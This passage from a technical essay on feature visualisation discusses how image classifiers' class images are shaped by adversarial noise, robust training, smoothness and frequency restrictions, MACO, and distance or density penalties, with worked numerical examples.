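Another reply, Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights and must be picking up the same patterns, as they had claimed. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they also accepted Nakkiran's result and said that they had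 never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed that useful patterns are at least partly responsible, so removing the bugs would not be enough.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made noise-like images that caused the same features in a standard classifier as real photographs did, then trained new networks on them by several methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reaches with real pictures. Features from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures, reached only 14.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training, which counts against the idea that they are fundamental features of cats and dogs. The objection matters less for class images, though,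 because the classifier under study may still be using a shortcut that only label-trained classifiers use.

"Invisible" is also a little too strong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. People may be able to pick up some of these patterns when they have a few labels to choose from, even if they would never use them to recognise an object.

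### Class images from robust networks

If standard training is what makes the noise possible, a different kind of training should change the class images. Robust training looks for the small change to each photograph that does the most damage and trains on the damaged version:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

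Here $\delta$ is the change, $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted length, and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss. A network trained this way is called robust. A typical value of $\varepsilon$ for ImageNet is 3, slightly less than the 3.9 that was enough to add 15 to the linear score.

Engstrom and colleagues ran the search without any penalty or smoothing on robust and standard versions of ResNet-50. They maximised single features in the layer just below the class scores, starting from noise, plain grey and random photographs. The robust network produced recognisable patterns, and a given feature produced the same concept from different starting points. That concept also appeared in the real test photographs that activated the feature most. The standard network produced patterns that people found hard to interpret.

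Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did the same for whole classes and got varied and fairly realistic pictures of birds, dogs and household objects. Their search was simple, but it used real data. Each search started from a blurry random picture drawn from a distribution that they had fitted to real photographs of the class, so the start already had plausible colours and layout. The search also had to stay within a distance of 40 from that start, which is a mild restriction by the standards of the field.

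Results from Salvatore and colleagues suggest that the starting point matters. Using 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, they started each search from pure noise and stopped once the class probability passed 90%. A network that withstood attacks on 43% of test pictures still produced static for every class. Even the networks that withstood attacks on 60% and 71% produced recognisable animals for only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. Robust training therefore makes recognisable images much easier to get but doesn't guarantee them.

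Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator. Their images did better on a measure that rewards confident classification by another network (259 against 233) but much worse on a measure of similarity to real photographs (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They suggest that their images are in effect adversarial examples for the scoring network. If so, even a recognisable class image can contain evidence that only networks respond to.

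Robust networks do not settle which explanation of the noise is right, because both predict the result. On the accident view, robust training checks the scores in a small ball around every photograph, so less of the nearby space goes unchecked. On the view of Ilyas and colleagues, it stops the network from relying on patterns that a small change can reverse. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a similar split in the literature. Some researchers think robust training makes networks learn higher-level features, while others conjecture that it keeps the gradients close to real images. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives theoretical support for the feature view. It proves, for a small network and artificial data containing both robust and fragile patterns, that standard training mainly learns the fragile ones and that robust training suppresses them.

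A robust network cannot substitute for a standard one. The robust ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was 45% accurate, whereas the standard ResNet-50 that Salvatore and colleagues examined was 76.5% accurate. The robust model presumably does not use some of the patterns that make the standard one accurate. Its class images show what it has learned, so someone who wants to know what a standard network in use has learned still has to deal with the noise.

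### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say there is still no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, and propose that superposition is a major cause and perhaps the main one. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions for, so features have to share neurons and interfere with one another. Many small changes to unrelated features could then add up to a strong response for the wrong class. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they showed only that robust training changes superposition.

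This third explanation may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that robust training makes a network drop the fragile patterns, so it has fewer features to store and less need to share neurons between them. In a synthetic dataset where the fragile patterns were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those patterns.

Salvatore and colleagues are more sceptical of the feature view. Their more robust networks tended to have a lower participation ratio and a greater distance from noise to the nearest confident image. They argue that robust networks shrink the whole region they assign to a class, rather than only ignoring particular patterns. This evidence is suggestive, but a network that stopped using thousands of fragile patterns might well show the same shrinkage, and a correlation across 18 networks cannot distinguish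 the two explanations. Even their most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs.

Other recent papers assume that robust networks have more meaningful gradients and try to explain why. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Srinivas and colleagues that an ideal classifier's gradients point along the meaningful part of the data if and only if the classifier is insensitive to changes that lead away from the data. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) applies this by measuring the distance between images with a robust network's features, so that noise-like changes count as large.

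I think the relabelling experiment with fixed labels shows decisively that some of the noise predicts the class, and Nakkiran's experiment shows equally convincingly that some of it doesn't. Neither measures how much of each kind a class image contains, because both made small changes to photographs, while the search for a class image usually starts from static and may change it much more.

### What each explanation implies for a penalty

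If the noise is an accident, it reflects how the network behaves on images it will hardly ever receive, and removing it loses nothing important. A penalty that keeps the search near real photographs then limits it to images for which the network's outputs are meaningful. However, the penalty may add content of its own, such as the grass around the lawn mower.

If the noise contains patterns that the network relies on, a penalty that removes it makes the class image easier to read but less complete. Ilyas and colleagues likewise argue that restrictions meant to make explanations look sensible hide features the network uses, and that an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless training changes too.

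This worry applies more to some penalties than to others. A general restriction such as smoothness may delete fragile patterns altogether. A distance penalty could in principle leave them in place and only stop the search from exaggerating them, because real photographs also contain these patterns at their natural strength, and the network learned them from those photographs. Viewers would still not see them in the finished image, so a high score for a readable class image would not show that the readable part produced the score.

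Under either explanation, it matters how the penalty measures distance. In the linear example, a movement of 3.9 raised the probability of a class from 0.1% to near certainty, so a penalty on plain pixel distance would have to be very strong to prevent this. If the penalty instead measures distance in the network's own features, a search could bring the features close to those of real goldfish without producing an image that looks anything like a goldfish. Engstrom and colleagues took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one until a standard network gave it nearly the same features as the other. To a person, the altered photograph still looked almost exactly as it had before.

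## Restrictions based on smoothness, size and frequency

Most of the noise in an unrestricted class image consists of sharp colour changes from one pixel to the next. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A search can therefore remove much of the noise by limiting how extreme the pixels become or how abruptly they change, without comparing the image to any particular photograph. Such restrictions first made class images readable in the 2010s, and researchers still combine them. Flovik's 2025 search, for instance, combines penalties on large pixel values and abrupt changes with random transformations of the image.

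It is not fully clear why the noise is so fine. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to layers that skip or merge positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) offer a different hypothesis in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. In the first layer of the networks they studied, neurons for coarse edges had an average activation of 90, and neurons for fine edges only 5.4. Fine edges may therefore need larger weights to affect later neurons. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would be largest for fine detail.

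### Limiting the size of pixel values

The penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ that Simonyan and colleagues used is in effect the squared distance from a grey image, because its zero point, the average of over a million photographs, is close to plain grey. Yosinski and colleagues applied it as an operation after each step:

$$x \leftarrow (1-\theta)\,x$$

The gradient of the penalty is $2\lambda x$, so for a step size $\eta$ the two versions agree when $\theta = 2\eta\lambda$. The shrinking keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but the search fails if the shrinking is too strong.

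Subtracting an L2 penalty, $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, from the class score does little to remove static. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$, the picture with the highest penalised score is $w/(2\lambda)$. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the contrast but leaves the pattern unchanged, so if the weights look like static, the picture does too. The penalty also penalises visible objects much more than faint noise. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, it is about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image whose 150,528 values each differ from grey by 0.01, and about 9,400 for one whose values typically differ from grey by 0.25.

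*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) aimed the penalty more narrowly at extreme pixels by raising each pixel's distance from grey to the sixth power. A pixel twice as far from grey as a typical one adds 64 times as much to the penalty, and one half as far adds almost nothing. The paper also set a hard upper limit on this distance, but when that limit was used alone, pixels tended to cluster at it.

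### Total variation and blurring

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Leaving out constants, Mahendran and Vedaldi's version for one colour channel is

$$TV_\beta(x) = \sum_{v,u} \Big( (x_{v,u+1}-x_{v,u})^2 + (x_{v+1,u}-x_{v,u})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2}$$

where $v$ is the row, $u$ the column, and $\beta$ controls how heavily large jumps count. Take a row of pixels that goes from black (0) to white (1). With $\beta = 1$, a single jump costs 1, and so does a gradual change in ten steps of 0.1. With $\beta = 2$ the jump still costs 1, but the gradual change costs only $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

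The standard choice, $\beta = 1$, therefore allows sharp edges, but it left isolated bright or dark spikes when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to reconstruct photographs from their features. Values of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but made the pictures blurrier, and the researchers settled on 2. They also showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions made with no, weak or strong restrictions and asked which was easier to understand. Using at least a weak restriction always helped, and for the deepest layers a strong one was clearly better. These results are for reconstructions, not class images, though both were made with the same restrictions.

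Blurring the picture every few steps has a similar effect. A picture can be treated as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that cross it once or twice to fine ones that repeat every two pixels. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture. A Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel leaves a wave that repeats every 20 pixels at about 95% of its strength, and cuts one that repeats every two pixels to about 1%. Scaling down all the pixel values, by contrast, weakens every wave equally. *Feature Visualization* describes blurring as a squared-norm penalty that weights each wave according to its frequency.

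Edges contain high frequencies, as noise does, so blurring removes real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, does somewhat better. Yosinski and colleagues also tried setting unimportant pixels to zero, and tested 300 random combinations of their restrictions. The combination they liked best blurred the image every four steps and shrank pixel values very slightly, without setting any to zero.

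A gentler option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps adding it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies this method to image generators and weakens the blur as the search goes on, so that coarse shapes form first.

### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another approach puts no cost on the picture itself. Before each step, the program moves, resizes or rotates the picture slightly at random, so the search in effect maximises an average:

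$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S_c(\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the random transformation. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes that repeat every two pixels. A shift of one pixel swaps the light and dark stripes, which turns the strongest positive match into the strongest negative one. Over many random shifts, these matches cancel on average. If the stripes repeat every 40 pixels, a one-pixel shift keeps about 99% of the match.

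At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* padded the picture by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8, and cropped off the padding. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that shifts alone gave larger and crisper structures in a class image for "tree frog". Shifting has an advantage over blurring because it keeps sharp edges sharp.

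However, deeper networks need more and larger transformations, according to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). The paper also reports that for some modern networks, no number of transformations is enough when the search uses the standard wave-based method.

### Searching over waves instead of pixels

That wave-based method stores the picture as a list of wave strengths and positions, and changes those:

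$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the stored numbers, $w$ multiplies each by a factor that is larger for coarse waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, the inverse Fourier transform, adds the waves up into a picture. Coarse waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so *Feature Visualization* chooses $w$ so that a typical photograph would have stored numbers of about equal size at every frequency. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so it measures their correlations in the training set and searches over uncorrelated combinations of them.

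If $w$ is 1 divided by the frequency, the factor for a wave that repeats 2 times across the image is 50 times as large as for one that repeats 100 times. Plain gradient ascent applies the factor twice, once in the gradient and once in converting the step back to pixels, so the coarse wave grows 2,500 times as fast if the objective is equally sensitive to both waves. Adam evens out the gradient sizes, which reduces the ratio to about 50.

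Scaling by $w$ matters more than the use of waves. Without $w$, plain gradient ascent over waves takes the same steps as over pixels, apart from the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the use of waves with suppressing noise, but their formula has no scaling factor like $w$. The random transformations in the same loop, or the details of their optimiser, may explain more of the noise reduction.

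The method does not move the peaks of the score, and it is uncertain whether it leads the search to different peaks or only speeds it up. In *Feature Visualization*, the pictures kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that the searches had not finished. A very long search might therefore bring some of the noise back.

The full method was still in use in 2025, when *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* combined frequency factors, a colour correction and random transformations with pixel noise that decreased to zero over 2,048 steps.

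### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues tested the wave-based method on a vision transformer by making ten class images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaging the strengths of the waves. The fine waves were much stronger than in ImageNet photographs, a problem they did not see with older networks. Their remedy, magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), does not adjust the strengths during the search.

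Each wave has an amplitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests and troughs of many waves line up, so the phases carry most of what people use to recognise objects. MACO works as follows:

1. Compute the amplitude of every wave in each of a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average them. This gives one fixed amplitude per frequency.
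2. Give every wave a random phase.
3. Add up the waves to get a picture, cut out a random part (on average about a quarter of the picture), resize it and add a little noise.
4. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the phases and change only the phases.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 256 times in the published experiments, and add up the waves once more.

In symbols, the search is

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[S_c\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

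where $D$ is the set of photographs. There is no penalty strength to choose. The squared norm of a picture depends only on its amplitudes, so MACO fixes it exactly. The same is true of total variation with $\beta = 2$, if we count opposite edges of the picture as neighbours. The search cannot raise the score by adding contrast or fine detail overall. It can only rearrange what is there.

MACO is a borderline case among general restrictions because it uses real photographs. But it averages their amplitudes over all classes, so a goldfish and a lawn mower get the same amplitudes. The starting picture already has these amplitudes, and with random phases it looks like clouds. The restriction therefore can't introduce grass into the image of a lawn mower, and it gives no information about what a lawn mower looks like.

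Fel and colleagues used FlexiViT, another vision transformer, to measure the effect of each part of the method. The distance in the table is the Fréchet inception distance, which uses another network's features to compare a set of class images with real photographs, and lower distances are better.

| Method | Random transformations | Distance from photographs | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | yes | 208.1 | 5.05 |
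| MACO | no | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Wave-based method | yes | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Wave-based method | no | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Fixing the amplitudes improved this measure only when combined with the random crops and noise. The pictures closer to photographs also had lower class scores, as we would expect if noise in the pictures contributed to the score.

In other tests MACO did clearly better than the older wave-based method. Six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of the wave-based images. In an experiment with 174 people, MACO images helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a class neuron more. The wave-based images did not help significantly more than showing no images.

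An image with natural amplitudes can still contain patterns that people cannot see, because the search can arrange the fine waves in any way while keeping them at their usual strength. Fel and colleagues also concede that the restriction may be too strict, since a class image may have to depart from the amplitudes of photographs to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then describe the resulting image in words. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these images to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when they maximised the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. For the vision transformer, the choice of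 what to maximise mattered far more than keeping the amplitudes natural.

### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get a similar preference for coarse structure without waves. They build the picture from layers of different resolution, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, and change all of them at the same time:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

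$P_r$ is the layer with $r \times r$ pixels, and the tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. One value in the 8 × 8 layer controls a block of about 28 × 28, or 784, pixels in the full picture, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If all 784 gradients have the same sign, the sum is about 784 times as large as a typical one, but only about 28 times as large if their signs are random. Large areas of consistent colour therefore form quickly. The finest layer can still represent any picture, including static, so here too the method changes the path of the search without ruling out any picture.

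In the published experiments, the search took only 100 steps, with pixel noise and random shifts of up to 56 pixels. The finished picture had the balance of low and high spatial frequencies typical of photographs, although the method does not impose it. Optimising pixels directly produced noise, and adding random shifts, pixel noise and several networks produced some structure but not a coherent scene. Fort and Whitaker say they have no full theory of why the layers help so much.

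Their targets were captions, matched by CLIP networks, rather than a classifier's class neurons. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) has since applied the method to other networks that combine pictures and text, using a plain grey base and layers from 8 × 8 upwards. It is less clear how well the method works for ordinary class scores.

### Why the same pattern appears again and again

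Class images made under these restrictions often contain the same fragment many times. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for "bell pepper" that show scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Mahendran and Vedaldi could easily find parts of frogs, swans and cheeseburgers in their class images, but called the pictures "fragmented and scrambled". Zhu and Cangelosi still got repeated ladybugs from MobileNet in 2025.

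None of these restrictions prevents the search from repeating a pattern across the image. Suppose one copy of a pepper's shiny skin adds 3 to the class score and 1 to the total variation penalty. Six copies can then add up to 18 to the score and 6 to the penalty, which raises the net gain from 2 to as much as 12. Random shifts barely affect a patch of skin, so they don't discourage extra copies. Restricting the amplitudes of the image's frequencies doesn't help either, because moving a pattern changes only the phases, and a dozen scattered copies have roughly the same balance of coarse and fine waves as one.

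The design of many classifiers makes copying a pattern across the image especially effective at raising the class score. ResNet-50 averages each feature over a 7 × 7 grid of positions just before it computes the class scores, so a pattern that activates a feature at one position contributes 1/49 of what it would if it activated the feature at all 49. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CaffeNet has no such averaging and activation maximisation on it still produces scattered peppers.

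Nguyen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The network may have learned only local details. Or it may have learned the whole object, but the search adjusts pixels separately, which makes details easier to produce than a large, coordinated shape. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions support the first cause to some extent. When they matched the features of a monkey photograph in a layer near the class scores, they got several copies of the animal or its parts, so that layer evidently represents the scrambled picture and the original in nearly the same way. But Yosinski and colleagues produced beetles with a coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. A network can respond to both whole objects and fragments, so a class image full of fragments is weak evidence that the network has learned nothing larger.

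Attempts to prevent the copies mostly work around the problem. Fel and colleagues fade out the parts of the picture that received little gradient during the search, which makes the picture easier to read but leaves the underlying pixels unchanged. Fort and Whitaker steer the picture away from the caption "multiple exposure" and, for flags, towards "cohesive single subject", which is impossible with a classifier that has never learned from text. Other researchers have concentrated the changes near the centre of the picture, or started from an average of real photographs of the class. Starting from an average adds information about how whole objects of that class are usually positioned in a photograph, which smoothness restrictions cannot provide.

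## What it means to penalise distance from real data

Photographs of every class share smoothness and natural amplitudes, so restrictions based on these properties cannot favour a whole pepper over six scattered pieces. A distance penalty can, because it compares the picture with real images during the search. The objective becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; S_c(x) - \lambda\, D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the picture's distance from a reference set of real images and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Yamauchi and colleagues write the search in the same general form, with any penalty in place of $D$. The minus sign makes distance a cost. With $\lambda = 1$, a picture with a class score of 20 at distance 6 is worth 14, and one with a score of 17 at distance 1 is worth 16, so the second picture wins.

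In *Optimizing inputs*, a lecture on deep learning, Fleuret minimises the penalty minus the class score, which is equivalent to maximising the score minus the penalty. Fleuret's penalty measures fine detail at several scales, so it is a general restriction, but the signs work the same way. Adding $\lambda D$ to the score being maximised would reward distance instead.

### Choosing a distance

The formula does not specify where to measure the distance, what to measure it from, or which units to use. These choices can affect the class image more than $\lambda$ does.

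Distance is simplest to measure in pixels, but pixel distance is a poor measure of visible content. In the linear classifier described earlier, drawing a visible goldfish adds about 1,250 times as much squared distance per point of score as the invisible noise does.

A penalty can instead compare features, as in the systems that match the internal features of photographs. The distance then depends on what the network computes from the picture, such as how much fur or grass it detects. But such a penalty can miss large visible differences, as Engstrom and colleagues showed with pairs of photographs.

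The table lists the usual reference points for measuring distance. $\varphi(x)$ is either the pixels or the features of an image $x$, $x_i$ is a real example, $\mu_c$ is the average of $\varphi$ over class $c$, and $p$ is the probability density of real data.

| Measured from | Distance $D(x)$ | What an overwhelming penalty returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest real example | $\min_i \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert^2$ | A match for one real example |
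| Class average | $\lVert \varphi(x) - \mu_c \rVert^2$ | A match for the average |
| Whole distribution | $-\log p(\varphi(x))$ | A match for the most probable values |

Suppose a feature is −3 in the half of the goldfish photographs where the fish faces left and +3 in the half where it faces right. The average is 0, which matches no photograph. Let the class score rise by 1 for each unit of this feature, and let the penalty weight $\lambda$ be 0.5. If the penalty is the squared distance from the average, the best value is 1, which is two units from the nearest real fish. If it is the squared distance from the nearest example, the best value is 4, which is only one unit from a real fish. However, this second objective also has a lower peak at −2, and a search that starts below 0 ends up there. The nearest-example penalty therefore keeps the result closer to real data but makes it depend more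 on the starting point.

*Feature Visualization* describes a nearest-example penalty by Wei and colleagues, who compared each patch of the picture with the closest patches in a database taken from the training photographs. The article regards this as an approximation to a full model of real images, at least for colour. The same idea has been applied to language models. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) searched for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen text. Rumbelow has explained that the search penalises distance from the nearest real token, one of the fixed pieces of text the model reads.

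Units matter because a change of 1 may be ordinary in one feature and unheard of in another. Plain squared distance treats the two changes as equal. The alternative is to measure in units of real variation:

$$D(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the real data. The matrix $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance.

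### A worked example with two features

Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of two features, with weights $w = (1, 5)$. The real data have variance 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second, so real images typically differ from the mean by about 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, and let $\delta$ be the displacement from the mean.

With plain squared distance, the search maximises

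$$\delta_1 + 5\delta_2 - 0.5\,(\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2)$$

The slope is zero where $1 - \delta_1 = 0$ and $5 - \delta_2 = 0$, so the optimum lies $(1, 5)$ from the mean. In units of real variation, the search maximises

$$\delta_1 + 5\delta_2 - 0.5\left(\frac{\delta_1^2}{1} + \frac{\delta_2^2}{0.01}\right)$$

The condition for the second feature becomes $5 - 100\,\delta_2 = 0$, and the optimum lies $(1, 0.05)$ from the mean.

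| Distance | Displacement | In standard deviations | Gain in class score | Share of gain from second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 5) | (1, 50) | 26 | 96% |
| Units of real variation | (1, 0.05) | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 20% |

The plain optimum is 50 standard deviations from the mean in a feature that real images hardly use. If that feature is a pattern of fine static, the class image is full of static. The penalty is meant to remove this static, and it does so by measuring distance in units of real variation. The remaining 20% matches the second feature's share of the variance in the class score across real images, where the first feature contributes 1 and the second contributes 5² × 0.01 = 0.25. The second class image therefore gives each feature the share it has in separating high-scoring photographs from low-scoring ones.

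But the network is five times as sensitive to the second feature as to the first, which a displacement of 0.05 doesn't show. A network with weights (1, −5) responds to the second feature in the opposite way, yet its optimum is (1, −0.05), so the two class images would look almost the same. Anyone who wants to know how the network could be fooled needs to see its response to the second feature, which the penalty almost removes from the image.

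Weakening the penalty does not make the second feature more prominent relative to the first. For a linear score the displacement is $\Sigma w / (2\lambda)$, so lowering $\lambda$ to 0.05 gives (10, 0.5), with the features still in a ratio of 20 to 1. The units determine this ratio, and $\lambda$ only changes the size of the displacement. Real networks are not linear, so $\lambda$ can change the ratio there as well, but the example shows that it need not.

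Correlated features cause a different problem. Let the first feature measure how much lawn mower a picture contains and the second how much grass, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the class score doesn't depend on grass, so $w = (1, 0)$. With plain distance and $\lambda = 0.5$, the optimum is (1, 0), a mower with no extra grass. With distance measured in units of real variation, the optimum is (1, 0.9). All the grass in this class image comes from the penalty, because a mower without grass is rare among the photographs and adding the grass lowers $D$ from about 5.3 to 1 without changing the score.

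Real variation is also hard to measure. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, while the sixth layer of CaffeNet has 4,096 features. The photographs of one class can vary in at most 1,279 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in about 2,800 others, and the penalty for moving in those directions is infinite. One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance. In the two-feature example, adding 0.01 doubles the displacement in the second feature from 0.05 to 0.10. The constant therefore controls how far the image's features can move in directions where real photographs vary little.

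### From no penalty to an overwhelming one

At $\lambda = 0$ the search is unrestricted and usually produces noise. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the class score stops affecting the result and the search returns the reference data. Montavon and colleagues note that strengthening a penalty on distance from a single reference picture makes the result converge on that picture and lose its information content. With the same reference, a goldfish detector and a tumour detector would then yield the same image.

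A small change in $\lambda$ can replace the best picture with a completely different one. For example, one picture might have a class score of 100 at distance 50, and another a score of 20 at distance 5. The distant picture has the higher penalised score until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.8, after which the near one does. Gradient ascent that starts close to the distant picture may still stay there after the near one becomes better.

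*Feature Visualization* arranges all restrictions along a spectrum from unrestricted search to real photographs. Weak restrictions avoid misleading correlations but reveal less about how the network behaves in use. Strong restrictions produce realistic pictures but make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the restriction.

According to Montavon and colleagues, the best place on this spectrum depends on the purpose. Someone checking a network for faults should above all avoid a penalty that keeps images too close to the data, since it could hide interesting failures. A mild preference for natural colours may be enough. For learning about a class that the network already predicts correctly, a weak penalty is the greater danger, because the highest-scoring image may lie far from the data and not represent the class. I think this is the right way to frame the question, but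 the two aims are harder to separate in practice, since people often make class images because they do not know whether the network has learned the class correctly.

The value of $\lambda$ means little on its own. Doubling every class score leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but has the same effect on the search as halving $\lambda$. Storing pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies squared pixel distances by 65,025. Reporting the class score and distance of the finished image alongside those of real photographs is more informative. Showing images for several values of $\lambda$ also helps, because readers can see which content appears only when the penalty is strong.

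### The penalty as a probability

Even a perfect classifier would need a penalty. Fleuret illustrates this with height: a three-metre man is extremely improbable, but a three-metre human would be more likely to be a man than a two-metre human would. As a rough example, if men average 1.78 m and women 1.65 m, both with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and there are equally many of each, the odds that a person is a man are about 1,900 to 1 at two metres and more than 500 trillion to 1 at three metres. Without a penalty, a search for the height most likely to be classified as male would therefore keep increasing the height without limit.

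A classifier estimates the probability of a class given an input. To find a typical man, we need the reverse, the probability of an input given the class. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log P_c(x) + \log p(x) - \log P(c)$$

$P_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, $p(x)$ is the density of real inputs, and $P(c)$ is how common the class is. Because $P(c)$ does not depend on $x$, maximising $\log P_c(x) + \log p(x)$ finds the most probable input for the class, as Montavon and colleagues point out. In the heights example, that input is 1.78 m. Maximising this sum is the same as using the penalty $D(x) = -\log p(x)$ with $\lambda = 1$.

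This reading holds only up to errors in the classifier and the density model, and only for the log-probability. Most searches maximise the class score, which equals

$$S_c(x) = \log P_c(x) + \log \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}$$

The extra term grows when any class score grows, so a search on the raw score also favours pictures that raise class scores in general. Even with a perfect density model, the search no longer finds the most probable input for the class. The probabilistic interpretation also fixes the penalty strength $\lambda$ at 1, whereas most researchers adjust it until the pictures look right.

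For a Gaussian distribution, $-\log p(x)$ is, up to a constant, half the squared distance from the mean, scaled by how much real data vary in each direction. The two-feature example with $\lambda = 0.5$ therefore added the log-density of Gaussian data to the class score, up to a constant. A penalty on plain squared distance also corresponds to a Gaussian log-density, but it assumes that real data vary equally in every direction.

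Montavon and colleagues compared two ways of penalising distance from real data, using a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits. One penalised squared distance from the average picture of the digit, and the other used a density model that combined a Gaussian term with patterns learned from the data. The classifier recognised both sets of images with full certainty, but only the density model gave sharp, realistic digits. The researchers add that natural images need more complex density models.

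A better density model does not guarantee a realistic picture, though, because the most probable image may not look like a photograph. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density and found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its density under the model, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred faces, the density had a 97% correlation with how small the image file became after compression. The models' densities may differ from the true ones, but a search that maximises the log-density of such a model would be pushed towards removing detail, and the class score would have to counteract this.

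### The smallest change to the distribution of photographs

Zhou and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026), replace the search for one picture with a search for a whole distribution of pictures. They start from the distribution $p$ of natural images and a score $s(x)$. In their experiments $s$ is the activation of an internal feature, but the mathematics would be the same for a class score. They then ask for the distribution $q$ that stays as close to $p$ as possible while reaching a required average score $m$:

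$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] \ge m$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over pictures drawn from $q$, of $\log\big(q(x)/p(x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ favours pictures that are rare under $p$. If natural images already reach the average $m$, the answer is $p$ itself. Otherwise it is

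$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

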